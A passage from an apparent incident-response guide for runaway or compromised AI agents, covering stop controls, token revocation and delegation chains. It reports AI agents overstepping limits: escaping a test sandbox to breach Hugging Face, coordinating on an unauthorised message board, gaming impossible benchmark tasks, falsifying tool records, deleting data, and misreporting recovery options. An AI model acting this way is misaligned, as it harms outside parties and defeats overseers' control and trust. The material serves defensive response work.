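The simplest kind is a loop, such as the nightly valve orders. Suppose the catalogue switches from single valves to boxes of fifty on a Monday. Pritchard's agent needs 200 valves, takes the old price of €2 from its memory and orders 200 units, which are now boxes. The agent calculates a cost of €400, which is below the approval limit, but the order actually costs €20,000. The supplier's confirmation lists 10,000 valves. Because this doesn't match the agent's record, the agent treats the order as failed and places it again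 the next night.

Loops between agents can be much faster. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which a small coordination fault makes agents replan repeatedly and pass unclear tasks to each other. The extra tool calls and messages strain the system until parts fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true.

An agent may need only one action to make a destructive mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to clear some stuck processes with a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before running.

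In the third kind, the agent pursues a goal beyond its authorised scope. For example, an agent that has to keep a server running might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. In a similar case in 2026, a deployed AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing ABC News. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and couldn't reverse the change.

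| Kind | Typical first sign | Most useful limit |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Many similar actions, or a large bill | A cap on quantity and spending |
| Destructive mistake | Missing data or a stopped service | Approval for irreversible actions, and separate backups |
| Pursuit beyond scope | A refused request, followed by attempts through other tools | Controls the agent can't change |

### What replaces the search for an intruder

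Security staff usually begin by asking how someone got in, so they look for stolen passwords, malicious software and unfamiliar addresses. In the valve case they would find none of these, because the orders came from the firm's own server with the correct order secret. If the agent is still running while they search, it costs the firm another €20,000 a day.

When there is no attacker, responders should establish what the agent's task was, what changed or failed just before the harmful behaviour began, and what the agent could reach that the task didn't require. In the valve case, a search for malware would miss all three answers: the task was a routine reorder, the catalogue had a new format, and the order system accepts any quantity.

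METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has proposed a longer list of questions for serious cases. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions, with which safeguards, and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also check whether the agent tried to deceive people and whether several copies worked together. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so these questions should wait until the agent has stopped.

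A short check for an attacker is still worthwhile, because a hijacked agent and a runaway one can look the same in the first hour. One person could spend thirty minutes tracing the source of the harmful instruction or quantity while the others contain the agent.

### How delay adds to the damage

If an agent acts at a steady rate, the number of actions it takes before it stops is:

actions = action rate × (detection time + decision time + propagation time)

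Detection ends when someone recognises the problem, decision ends when someone orders a stop, and propagation ends when the order has reached every part of the agent.

Suppose an agent takes 120 actions a minute. Staff need eight minutes to notice a problem and five to decide what to do, and the stop command takes two minutes to take effect. In those 15 minutes, the agent takes 1,800 actions. A preset cap of 200 actions would stop it after 100 seconds and prevent the other 1,600. Better monitoring that halved detection time would still allow 1,320.

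The cap has to cover the whole system. If the main agent and its two sub-agents are each allowed 200 actions, they can take 600 in total. If the system keeps creating sub-agents, its action rate rises, so the formula understates the total unless responders calculate it separately for each period.

A cap on the number of actions will not catch every runaway agent. The agent ordering valves places one order a night, so it would never reach a cap of 200. If the warehouse notices when the first lorry arrives on Friday morning, the agent has already placed four orders, worth €80,000 in total. Almost all the delay comes from detecting the problem. The firm needs a limit on value or quantity, such as an order system that holds any order over three times the usual amount. Even a cap of one action may be too high if the mistake is destructive.

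### What each stop leaves running

People often use "stop" for several different measures:

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Refuses further actions or spending above a set total | Work already accepted, agents with their own budgets, and the same agent once the budget resets |
| Rate limit | Spaces actions out | The whole agent, but more slowly |
| Circuit breaker | Cuts a connection automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold | Other connections, and work already handed over |
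| Pause | Suspends the agent's process | Timers, queued jobs, separate sub-agents and every credential |
| Credential removal | Makes a service refuse the agent's requests | The agent's process, jobs the service has already accepted, and some tokens until they expire |

A rate limit gives people time to respond but doesn't end the incident. At ten actions a minute instead of 120, the agent in the example takes 150 actions in 15 minutes instead of 1,800, but it would still reach 1,800 in three hours if nobody intervened. A rate limit works best with a budget. The service that receives the agent's requests should enforce both, because an agent that can edit its own settings could otherwise remove them.

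A circuit breaker needs a safe default. Gruetzemacher argues that if the breaker fails, the system should disconnect. For the purchasing agent, this means the payment service refuses payments whenever it can't read the day's total. The firm would occasionally pay suppliers late because of a faulty counter, but that is acceptable when an agent can send money.

A persistent agent that loses a credential may look for another way to continue. OpenAI's earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but the long-running model OpenAI describes often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment. If responders suspect that an agent is running out of control in this way, they should suspend its processes at the same time as they cancel its most dangerous credential.

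### Queued, half-finished and irreversible actions

An agent's actions may continue to have effects after it is stopped. When the engineer stops the purchasing agent on Friday, two valve orders may be waiting in the order system's overnight queue, and the system will send them to the supplier without the agent. Responders have to hold the queue and ring the supplier about the orders that have already gone out.

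The engineer should check sub-agents separately, since the payment sub-agent could still pay for the unwanted valves with its own token after the main agent stops. The engineer should list everything the main agent started and confirm that each item has ended.

An agent stopped partway through a transaction can repeat it after a restart. Suppose the payment service accepts a payment but the agent stops before it marks the invoice as paid. When the agent restarts, it finds an unpaid invoice and pays again. Responders should therefore sort recent actions into those that finished, those that never started and those whose outcome is unknown. They can settle the unknown ones by checking the records of the service that received the request. Duplicate payments are also less likely if the agent attaches a unique reference to every payment and the service rejects any reference it has already received.

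Responders can't fully reverse some actions and can only compensate for them. A supplier may take back unopened boxes for a fee, and the gym could return a customer to the waiting list, but the customer may already have missed the class. Publication is even harder to undo. In an evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model posted its results on a public GitHub page, although it had been instructed to post them only on Slack. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

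Responders should also be wary of an agent's account of what can be recovered. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. According to the agent's reply, a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. A firm should keep backups that its agents can't delete, and have a person try restoring from them before anyone declares the data lost.

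### The playbook for the valve orders

It is 09:00 on Friday, and the next run is at 02:00 on Saturday.

| Step | For the purchasing agent | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new actions | Suspend the processes and timer; disable the order secret and payment token | Each service refuses a test request |
| 2. Hold work in progress | Freeze the order queue; ask the supplier not to ship | The supplier confirms each order number |
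| 3. Account for every part | List sub-agents, scheduled jobs and copies | Each one has ended or has a reason to continue |
| 4. Check briefly for an attacker | Trace the quantity to its source | The source is the catalogue, or the team switches to the hijack playbook |
| 5. Sort the actions | Compare the agent's record with the order system and payment service | No outcome is unknown |
| 6. Undo or compensate | Cancel, return or resell the valves, starting with the nearest deadline | Pritchard and finance accept the remaining loss |
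| 7. Find the cause | Identify the task, the change and the missing limit | The fault recurs in a test copy |
| 8. Repair and replay | Correct the unit conversion; add a quantity limit to the order system | The old fault no longer produces a bad order |

The first step, stopping the agent, should not wait for agreement on whether this is a security incident, because the duty responder already has the authority to take it. The second step, calling the supplier, usually gets too little attention. If the supplier loads its lorries at noon, a call at 09:15 could save €40,000 that would be lost if responders waited for an analysis of the cause at 15:00.

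### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the best-documented case of agents running out of control without an attacker, OpenAI ran two models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model trained to be persistent. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

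The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates:

| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 27 June | An alert led responders to suspicious activity by test agents; on-call staff advised that they needn't stop the run |
| First repair | 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service; they rebuilt it and revoked credentials |
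| Premature return | 7–8 July | Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet early on 8 July |
| Attack | 11–13 July | Agents entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems; Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| Victim's disclosure | 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| OpenAI's discovery | 19 July | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
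| Attribution | 20 July | The two companies found matching credentials and other evidence |
| Public attribution | 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were involved |
| Containment | 20–29 July | OpenAI blocked the benchmark, then shut down the research model's workloads; it found one more version running on 29 July |
| Return to work | After containment | OpenAI approves each workload separately, and the report lists ExploitGym as still disabled |

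The decision on 27 June was the easiest chance to prevent the attack. Responders had already connected the alert to ExploitGym and seen the agents using a shared service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Another internal team had noticed the message board in May, but in early July its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response.

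The repair of 5–6 July fixed the weakness the agents had used but not the underlying cause. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they kept looking for other ways to get a passing score. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A review of the agents' assignments could have revealed this on 5 July, but responders looked for a technical weakness instead.

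OpenAI didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended together early on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't establish, and Hugging Face's own staff cut off the remaining access a day later. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That was reasonable, because a runaway agent looks like an intruder to its victim. The companies connected their investigations only when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them.

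On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first move to stop the tests. During that time agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. An agent taking 120 actions a minute, as in the earlier example, could take about 40,000 actions in that time.

OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. Staff should then pause the work unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because the work now stops when staff are unsure. But an agent taking 120 actions a minute could take 7,200 in that hour, so the rule doesn't replace an automatic cap. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests when nobody answers the alert. Its own retrospective estimate is that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

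### How reliable the accounts are

METR's investigation is independent, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of the response. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from the period up to 13 July, so the account of what happened on 19 July relies on OpenAI's report alone. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, which left out OpenAI's own investigation process and planned repairs. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information, although METR reports that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the removals marked in the text.

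METR also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material. METR caught the model making errors and warns that it probably missed others. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ran an open model on its own hardware because commercial models' safeguards couldn't distinguish its responders from attackers. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

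The two reports disagree on some points. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR found false tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests as far as it could tell, but OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Until these findings are reconciled, responders have another reason to check an agent's transcript against the records of the services it contacted.

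Neither report suggests that the agents set out to damage Hugging Face. One of the company's employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' intent matters for choosing a repair, but Hugging Face still had to close the routes, rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials, much as it would have after an ordinary break-in.

### What carries over to deployed agents

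The attack is weak evidence of how often an ordinary business agent will run out of control. OpenAI had switched off safeguards, given the agents hacking tasks and allowed some of them far more computation than its customers can use. OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments on one benchmark, adding the instructions and software from its coding product cut attempts to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%.

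The pressure of an impossible task is more likely to carry over to office work, where such tasks are common. In May, before the attack, a training agent received a spreadsheet task that referred to online files it couldn't open. It tried and failed to break into one of the few services it could reach. If Pritchard's agent has to buy a part that no approved supplier stocks, it needs an acceptable way to report failure, and its technical owner should investigate repeated refusals before the agent tries to get around a limit.

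The response problems apply most directly to a pump firm, which could also dismiss an early alert, restart after fixing only one route or overlook a copy that is still running. OpenAI had reported that all workloads from the model's family were shut down by 23 July, but it found another six days after that date. A small firm has fewer agents to find, though it also has fewer people to search for them.

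Detection can take far longer than the minutes in the formula. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed breaches of three real organisations by its models during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. At least three months passed between the first of those tests and the disclosure, though some of that time may have gone into investigation. These were tests, but a misconfigured business agent could go unnoticed in the same way if its actions look like ordinary work.

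In the gym case, which is the closest to everyday use, the assistant's user couldn't put the other customer back on the list because only the gym could do that. The registry entry for an agent that acts in other companies' systems should therefore include a contact to call at each company when one of the agent's actions needs reversing.

### Returning an agent to service

OpenAI restored access to its long-running model more carefully. After the unwanted behaviour during limited internal use, it paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It then trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session for the user to inspect.

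OpenAI then replayed a small set of the original situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

The method is sound, but there is little evidence that it works. OpenAI published no detection rate, and it notes that the model may not repeat the same behaviour in a replay. Its examples of low-severity behaviour include the command to end every process the model could, which did no harm only because it timed out. Responders should rate a near miss like this by the harm it would have done if it had worked.

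For the purchasing agent, Pritchard and the engineer could require the following before restarting it:

- The engineer has reproduced the fault with Monday's catalogue in a test copy, and it no longer occurs over many runs.
- The order system refuses a test order for 10,000 valves, whatever the agent requests.
- Every queued order and uncertain payment has a known outcome.
- Someone has tested the stop control again, including its effect on both sub-agents.
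- The agent can report that it couldn't complete an order, and Pritchard sees that report.

The second condition matters most because it holds even if the first repair was wrong. The agent should return with a low budget and no automatic ordering, and the engineer should raise the limit only after a full ordering cycle. If the agent encounters another unfamiliar catalogue during that cycle, Pritchard will learn more from its behaviour than from another week of ordinary orders.

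### When an ordinary stop fails

If the purchasing agent continues after responders have used its stop control, they can ask the model provider to block the model key. All three agents depend on that key, so blocking it would prevent all of them from choosing new actions. Next, responders would disconnect the server from the network and then cut its power. They would still need to make a separate call to deal with the queued orders.

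Gruetzemacher extends this idea to incidents in which nobody controls an AI system and regaining control is extremely costly. Responders would target what the system needs to operate, using measures in three classes of severity. The least severe measures apply within a single facility, the next restrict data centres, networks or robots, and the most severe shut down critical infrastructure such as power. Each class is justified only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure would cause.

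The paper recommends different approaches for accidents and adversaries. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers that work automatically and reset quickly, because the problem should end once the systems are separated. If an AI system is actively resisting control, responders should escalate in steps and keep each restriction until they have verified that the threat is gone. In either case, they have to remove the cause before lifting containment, or the incident can start again. Responders should bring systems back in a restricted "safe mode" for diagnosis.

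The Hugging Face incident doesn't fit this division well. The agents were trying to pass a test, but when one route was blocked, they found another, much as an adversary would. A quick reset failed within about a day. It seems safer to apply the stricter approach to any agent that has worked around one restriction, even if nobody believes it is hostile.

The framework is largely untested. Gruetzemacher supports circuit breakers by comparing them to stock-market halts and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors, but an agent, unlike a reactor, may look for another way to keep running. The paper doesn't explain how to detect an incident or verify its type, although the choice of response depends on both. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that the boundaries between the classes are unclear and that a practical version needs much more work. A firm can test the lowest class by disconnecting a test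 copy of its agent and checking an hour later whether anything is still placing orders.

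## How should responders deal with a compromised chain of delegation?

When an attacker controls one link in a delegation chain, stopping the agent that did the harm may not stop the attacker, who can use the same authority through another link or may hold a token that works even when none of the firm's agents are running. Responders have to find where the attacker got in and revoke all authority delegated from that point.

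### How authority reaches the payment sub-agent

Pritchard's approval covers both her mail and payments of up to €500, but the main agent's token opens only her mailbox. The payment service doesn't accept that token, so the payment sub-agent has to exchange it at the firm's identity provider, which also acts as the authorization server. Jones and colleagues define the steps:

1. The sub-agent sends the main agent's token to the authorization server as the "subject token", which identifies the person whose authority it wants to use.
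2. It can add an "actor token", which identifies the sub-agent itself. It also names the service it wants to reach and the access it needs there.
3. The server validates the tokens, applies its own rules and issues a new token for the payment service.

If the sub-agent sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. If it also sends an actor token, the server can issue a delegation token that names both parties, but the standard doesn't require this.

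| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Person named in the new token | Pritchard | Pritchard |
| Current actor | None | Payment sub-agent |
| Earlier actor | None | Main agent, if the server recorded it |

A delegation token lists the actors in a field called "act". "Act" entries can be nested, with the outermost naming the current actor and the innermost naming the first. For this payment, the outer entry would name the payment sub-agent and the inner one the main agent.

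Under the standard, a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". So a payment service that follows the standard won't refuse a token just because a compromised main agent appears further back in the chain. Responders have to cancel the token itself or block the payment sub-agent.

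This restriction is justified because, as McGuinness explains in *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a service without separately signed evidence of the earlier steps has to trust the latest issuer to have preserved the list faithfully. Investigators can still use the history to search for every payment that passed through the main agent.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The Drift token thefts of August 2025 show how far this kind of compromise can spread. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, says an investigation found that attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that customers had granted Drift.

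Google's investigators, Larsen and colleagues, report that the thefts from Salesforce accounts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attackers didn't need a customer's password or a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, which cut off this means of access for every customer at once.

Revoking the Drift tokens didn't end the incident, because the attackers had searched the stolen records for other credentials, such as cloud access keys and passwords. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, searched the same data and found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use. Revoking everything derived from the Drift tokens would not have affected these 104, because they had no technical connection to Drift.

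The damage was also wider than first estimated. On 28 August Google reported that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer that had dealt only with its Salesforce connection would have missed this, so responders should list everything the compromised link could reach, including services where they have seen no misuse.

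### The playbook for a stolen token

Suppose the engineer has let the hosted search service exchange the main agent's token for one of its own, so it can index new mail overnight. On Sunday, attackers break into the search service and copy its token and the secret it uses to identify itself. Nobody has restricted which tokens the service may request, so the attackers exchange the mail token for a payment token. On Tuesday at 09:00, finance notices a €450 payment that nobody requested.

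| Step | For the purchasing agent | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the compromised link | Trace the payment back through the payment and exchange logs | Responders know the highest link with unexplained actions |
| 2. List what received its authority | Tokens, sub-agents, queued payments, and passwords in the mail it could read | Each item has an issuer or a person to call |
| 3. Block new exchanges | Make the authorization server refuse exchanges based on Pritchard's approval | A test exchange fails |
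| 4. Revoke the grants | Cancel Pritchard's approval and every refresh token that came from it | No refresh token produces a new access token |
| 5. Deal with surviving tokens | Ask each service to reject them, or wait until they expire | Each service refuses a test request |
| 6. Review actions | Check everything done with this authority since Sunday | Each action is confirmed, reversed or written off |
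| 7. Reissue narrower authority | Give the search service a token that can only read mail | It can't obtain a payment token |

To find the compromised link, responders compare what each link did with what the link above it requested. Here the payment sub-agent's log contains no matching request. The authorization server's log shows that the search service requested a payment token at 03:08 that morning, which identifies the search service as the source even if the payment service recorded only Pritchard's name. If two links look equally suspicious, responders should assume the higher one is compromised, because cancelling its authority also cancels the lower one's.

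The first two steps could take hours, so when money is moving, responders should immediately block exchanges based on Pritchard's approval and investigate afterwards. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so a thief can use one stolen token to obtain several others. They also warn that if a server doesn't check which software is making the request, anyone holding a stolen token can exchange it. A token can include a "may_act" field that names the party allowed to act for its subject. If the main agent's token had named only the payment sub-agent in that field, and the server had enforced this, the search service could not have joined the chain unnoticed.

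As with a runaway agent, a service can carry out work it has already accepted even after the credential behind it is no longer valid. Zhu and Wang (2026) examined this with a small test suite in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. In three runs that only cancelled the task or withdrew the original authority, an already scheduled action still went through. In runs that also installed a block at the receiving service, it did not. The suite used no real outside services, so the results support the reasoning but don't show how often this happens in practice.

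Responders can also cut off too much. Suppose the payment sub-agent also pays invoices for the maintenance department, under that department's own approval. Deleting the sub-agent would stop both kinds of work. Zhu and Wang would let it continue only after explicitly moving it to the approval that is still valid. That is reasonable here because the attacker never controlled the sub-agent. If the attacker had controlled it, the maintenance department's approval would have been exposed too, and responders should revoke both approvals.

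They also distinguish between a confirmed stop, known remaining activity and missing evidence. A responder can record one of these three results for each service. If the payment company doesn't answer the phone, its entry should read "unknown", and the incident should stay open.

The period under review starts with Sunday's break-in and ends when the last token stops working. Pritchard should then approve any new authority herself, once someone has checked her account. *xChk* (2026), which describes an identity platform for agents, similarly requires recovery to come from a separately verified person or source of authority, not from an agent that has already lost its authority.

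### How long access can last after revocation

Some services check a token offline, by verifying the issuer's digital signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. These services will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Suppose each token lasts for a time L, and responders revoke Pritchard's approval and every refresh token at time 0.

If token exchanges also stop at time 0, nobody can obtain another token. All existing tokens were issued by then, so the exposure lasts at most L, the token lifetime.

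The limit is the same if exchanges continue but a child token can't outlive its parent. Every token the thief obtains after time 0 descends from one that existed before then, and those earlier tokens all expire by L.

The danger comes from a server that keeps allowing exchanges, gives each new token a full lifetime and doesn't check whether the original approval still exists. A thief can then exchange each token just before it expires. The first token lasts until L, the second until almost 2L, and so on:

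maximum exposure = k × L

Here k is the number of successive tokens in the chain, including the one that existed at time 0. If the server doesn't limit k, the thief can keep access indefinitely.

| Situation | 60-minute tokens | 5-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges stop, or children can't outlive parents | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chain of 3 tokens | 3 hours | 15 minutes |
| Chain of 12 tokens | 12 hours | 60 minutes |

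Twelve successive five-minute tokens last as long as one 60-minute token, and a simple program can make the exchanges needed to obtain them. If responders block exchanges 20 minutes after revoking the approval, the thief may obtain a last token just before the block. The thief could then keep access for up to 80 minutes after the revocation with 60-minute tokens, or 25 minutes with five-minute tokens. Services that allow for differences between clocks may accept a token for a minute or two longer.

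The engineer has to test which case applies, because Jones and colleagues say only that the old token's expiry "may" influence the new one's. Short lifetimes also make the purchasing agent more dependent on the authorization server. With five-minute tokens, the agent has to renew its access twelve times an hour and will stop almost immediately if the server fails. That seems acceptable for payments, though perhaps not for reading a public catalogue.

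The caps that restrain a runaway agent also limit the damage from slow revocation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends building them into the credential. If a token allows 20 payments of up to €500 each, losses can't exceed €10,000, however late it is revoked. But if each token exchange starts a new count, a chain of three tokens could allow losses of €30,000. The payment service should therefore count all payments against Pritchard's original approval.

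### Getting other companies to refuse a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request that tells an issuer to cancel a token. A server that supports it must be able to cancel refresh tokens and should be able to cancel access tokens. Responders should submit the refresh token if there is one, because cancelling it should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant, if the server supports that. Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token working.

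The server also returns a success response when the submitted token was never valid. An engineer who pastes in the wrong token would see the same response as if they had cancelled the right one, which is another reason to test whether each service refuses the old credential.

Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is of limited use against theft. They designed it for ordinary events such as logging out or uninstalling an application. Only the software that received a token can use this request to cancel it, so the pump firm can't use it to cancel the search service's token. Pritchard can withdraw her approval through the issuer's settings, or the issuer can cancel the token.

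A service can avoid relying on expiry by checking a token with the issuer each time it receives one. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines this query, which returns whether the token is active and what access it carries. Introspection is the best choice for payments if the service runs the check every time. If the service stores each result for ten minutes to save traffic, it may accept a token for up to ten minutes after the token is revoked.

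Introspection is harder across companies because the service needs permission to query every issuer it trusts. The result can also be out of date. Suppose the payment company's own authorization server issued the payment token in exchange for one from the pump firm. That server may correctly report its own token as active even after the pump firm has withdrawn Pritchard's approval.

In a third approach, one organisation notifies others when something changes. The Shared Signals Framework, from the identity standards body OpenID Foundation, carries security notices between organisations in near real time. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines messages for it, such as one reporting that a session has been revoked. The pump firm could use the framework to alert the payment company within seconds, but the two companies must set up the connection beforehand and use identifiers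 that both recognise. The payment company must also act on the notice, which may not identify tokens that the company issued further down the chain.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation as largely unsolved for chains of tokens that agents can restrict and pass on without contacting the issuer. Revocation is easier within one system. *ResidualAuth* (2026) notes that token exchange doesn't require a lasting link between tokens, but an organisation can still build revocation on top of it. Similarly, when someone deletes an agent on the *xChk* platform, the platform uses its record of parent and child agents to revoke the keys of every descendant. It can do this because it issues all the keys and records which agent created which. The pump firm, the search service and the payment company have no such shared record.

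### CoSAI's identity paper and the IETF drafts

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends delegation over impersonation for anything beyond simple tool calls, and bars any agent from receiving more authority than the party delegating to it. It advises organisations to limit the length of the chains they control and to issue delegation tokens that last from seconds to minutes. It also recommends that a central revocation service notify every component, and that each stop accepting a revoked token immediately.

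The paper's example is an invoice agent much like Pritchard's. The payment service checks the agent's role, the amount and a list of approved suppliers. If payments to a new supplier suddenly increase, security staff can reduce the agent's delegated access or require human approval for every payment. This is a good design because the most important checks don't depend on the model. But the example doesn't show how revocation would work through a second agent or an outside company, and the paper reports no trials.

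The paper's advice on cascading revocation is also weaker than it first appears. It requires cancelling everything downstream when an organisation retires an agent, but only recommends doing so during an incident. The paper also permits a "crew" of agents to share one account. If the main agent and its sub-agents did this, responders might be unable to tell which one the attacker controlled and would have to cut them all off. Separate identities are worth the extra administration for any agent that can spend money.

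The chain-length limit should apply when software requests a token exchange. A payment service that enforced the limit by counting the earlier actors in each token would be basing access decisions on history that Jones and colleagues exclude from them.

Several proposals would make that history more trustworthy. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries an explicit delegation chain that others can verify cryptographically. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record and check such a chain. Some of these disclose only certain actors, which could matter to a company that doesn't want to show a supplier its whole internal structure. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a common way to describe actors across different kinds of token.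 The separate proposal for receipts would add signed evidence from earlier steps.

These are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and many never become standards. Even if these do, they will help responders more with finding the compromised link than with cutting it off, because a token with a verified history still works until it expires or a service refuses it.

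### AULA

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. To connect technical permission to legal authority, the paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI system as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person. A legal document that software can also evaluate would define the agent's authority, and AULA would check this document when the agent acts. Revocation, which the paper calls a "legal kill switch", would end the agent's authority.

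At present the pump firm can cancel the search service's token while a contract still permits the service to process Pritchard's mail, or end the contract and forget to cancel the token. If the registry recorded that the service's authority came from the main agent, withdrawing the main agent's authority could end both the token and the contractual permission.

This would work only if the payment company and the search service consulted the registry. A service that checked it once an hour would be as exposed as one that accepts 60-minute tokens. A thief could also still use a stolen token at a company outside the scheme. The registry itself would be an attractive target, since whoever controlled it might be able to stop other organisations' agents or authorise false ones. Blycha and colleagues' open questions include the threat model, the registry's governance, the legislation it would need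 and empirical validation.

AULA is therefore a proposal for future infrastructure, so responders can't rely on it today. A firm can get part of the benefit from an ordinary contract. The search company could agree that its permission to use the mail ends when the firm revokes access. It could also agree to cancel any tokens it has passed on and confirm this within an hour.

### Who should narrow the authority?

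Before the purchasing agent restarts, someone has to decide how much authority each link should get. The main agent could work out what its sub-agents need, or software could check every action against what Pritchard originally approved. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a benchmark of 600 office tasks. Each task combined required work with actions that the user had reserved for later approval. In one, the agents had to check pending payments and prepare a batch, but not issue any payment. They had tools for both preparing and issuing payments, and there was no attacker.

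Without a defence, groups of agents under a supervisor completed 97.1% of the tasks but took a reserved action in 11.7% of them. The rate of reserved actions rose to 19.8% with three levels of supervision. Agents working as equals completed 86.1% of the tasks and took a reserved action in 0.7%. The supervisor usually left out the user's restriction at the first handoff, when it restated the task for the other agents.

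In the first defence, a separate agent turned the user's original request into a rule for each tool, and software checked every call against those rules. In the second, the agents passed the rules down the chain, and each agent could tighten but not loosen them.

| Result | Check against the original request | Pass rules down the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Fewer in every model configuration | None |
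| Most required calls blocked, in any configuration | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| Largest change in task completion | 4.5 percentage points | 36.3 percentage points |

In their summary, Xu and colleagues report a loss of 1.6 points for the first defence and up to 36.3 for the second, but the first figure is pooled and the second is a worst case. A fairer comparison, 4.5 against 36.3, still strongly favours checking against the original request. The second defence prevented every unauthorised action, but largely by blocking necessary work as well. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what later steps would require, so they made the rules too strict.

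RockCyber's *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026), an article from a security consultancy, presents the same figures as measurements of the disruption containment causes. It concludes that halting a whole chain will break far more legitimate work than checking calls against the original request. That may be true, but the benchmark doesn't show it, because neither defence halted a chain and the experiment included no stolen tokens or revocation. The experiment also approved every confirmation request automatically, so the completion figures leave out the time a real user would take to answer.

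CoSAI's rule that authority should narrow at each step is sound, but when reissuing authority, the engineer should base the limits on what Pritchard approved and have the payment service enforce them. Xu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project folder. A sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory, because the agent had access to the whole file system. Better instructions between the agents might have helped, but limiting access to the project folder would have protected everything outside it.

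For the purchasing agent, the engineer should test the new limits before the restart by trying to exchange the search service's new mail token for a payment token. If the server issues one, the attackers' route is still open.

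## Who must be told about an agent incident, and how soon?

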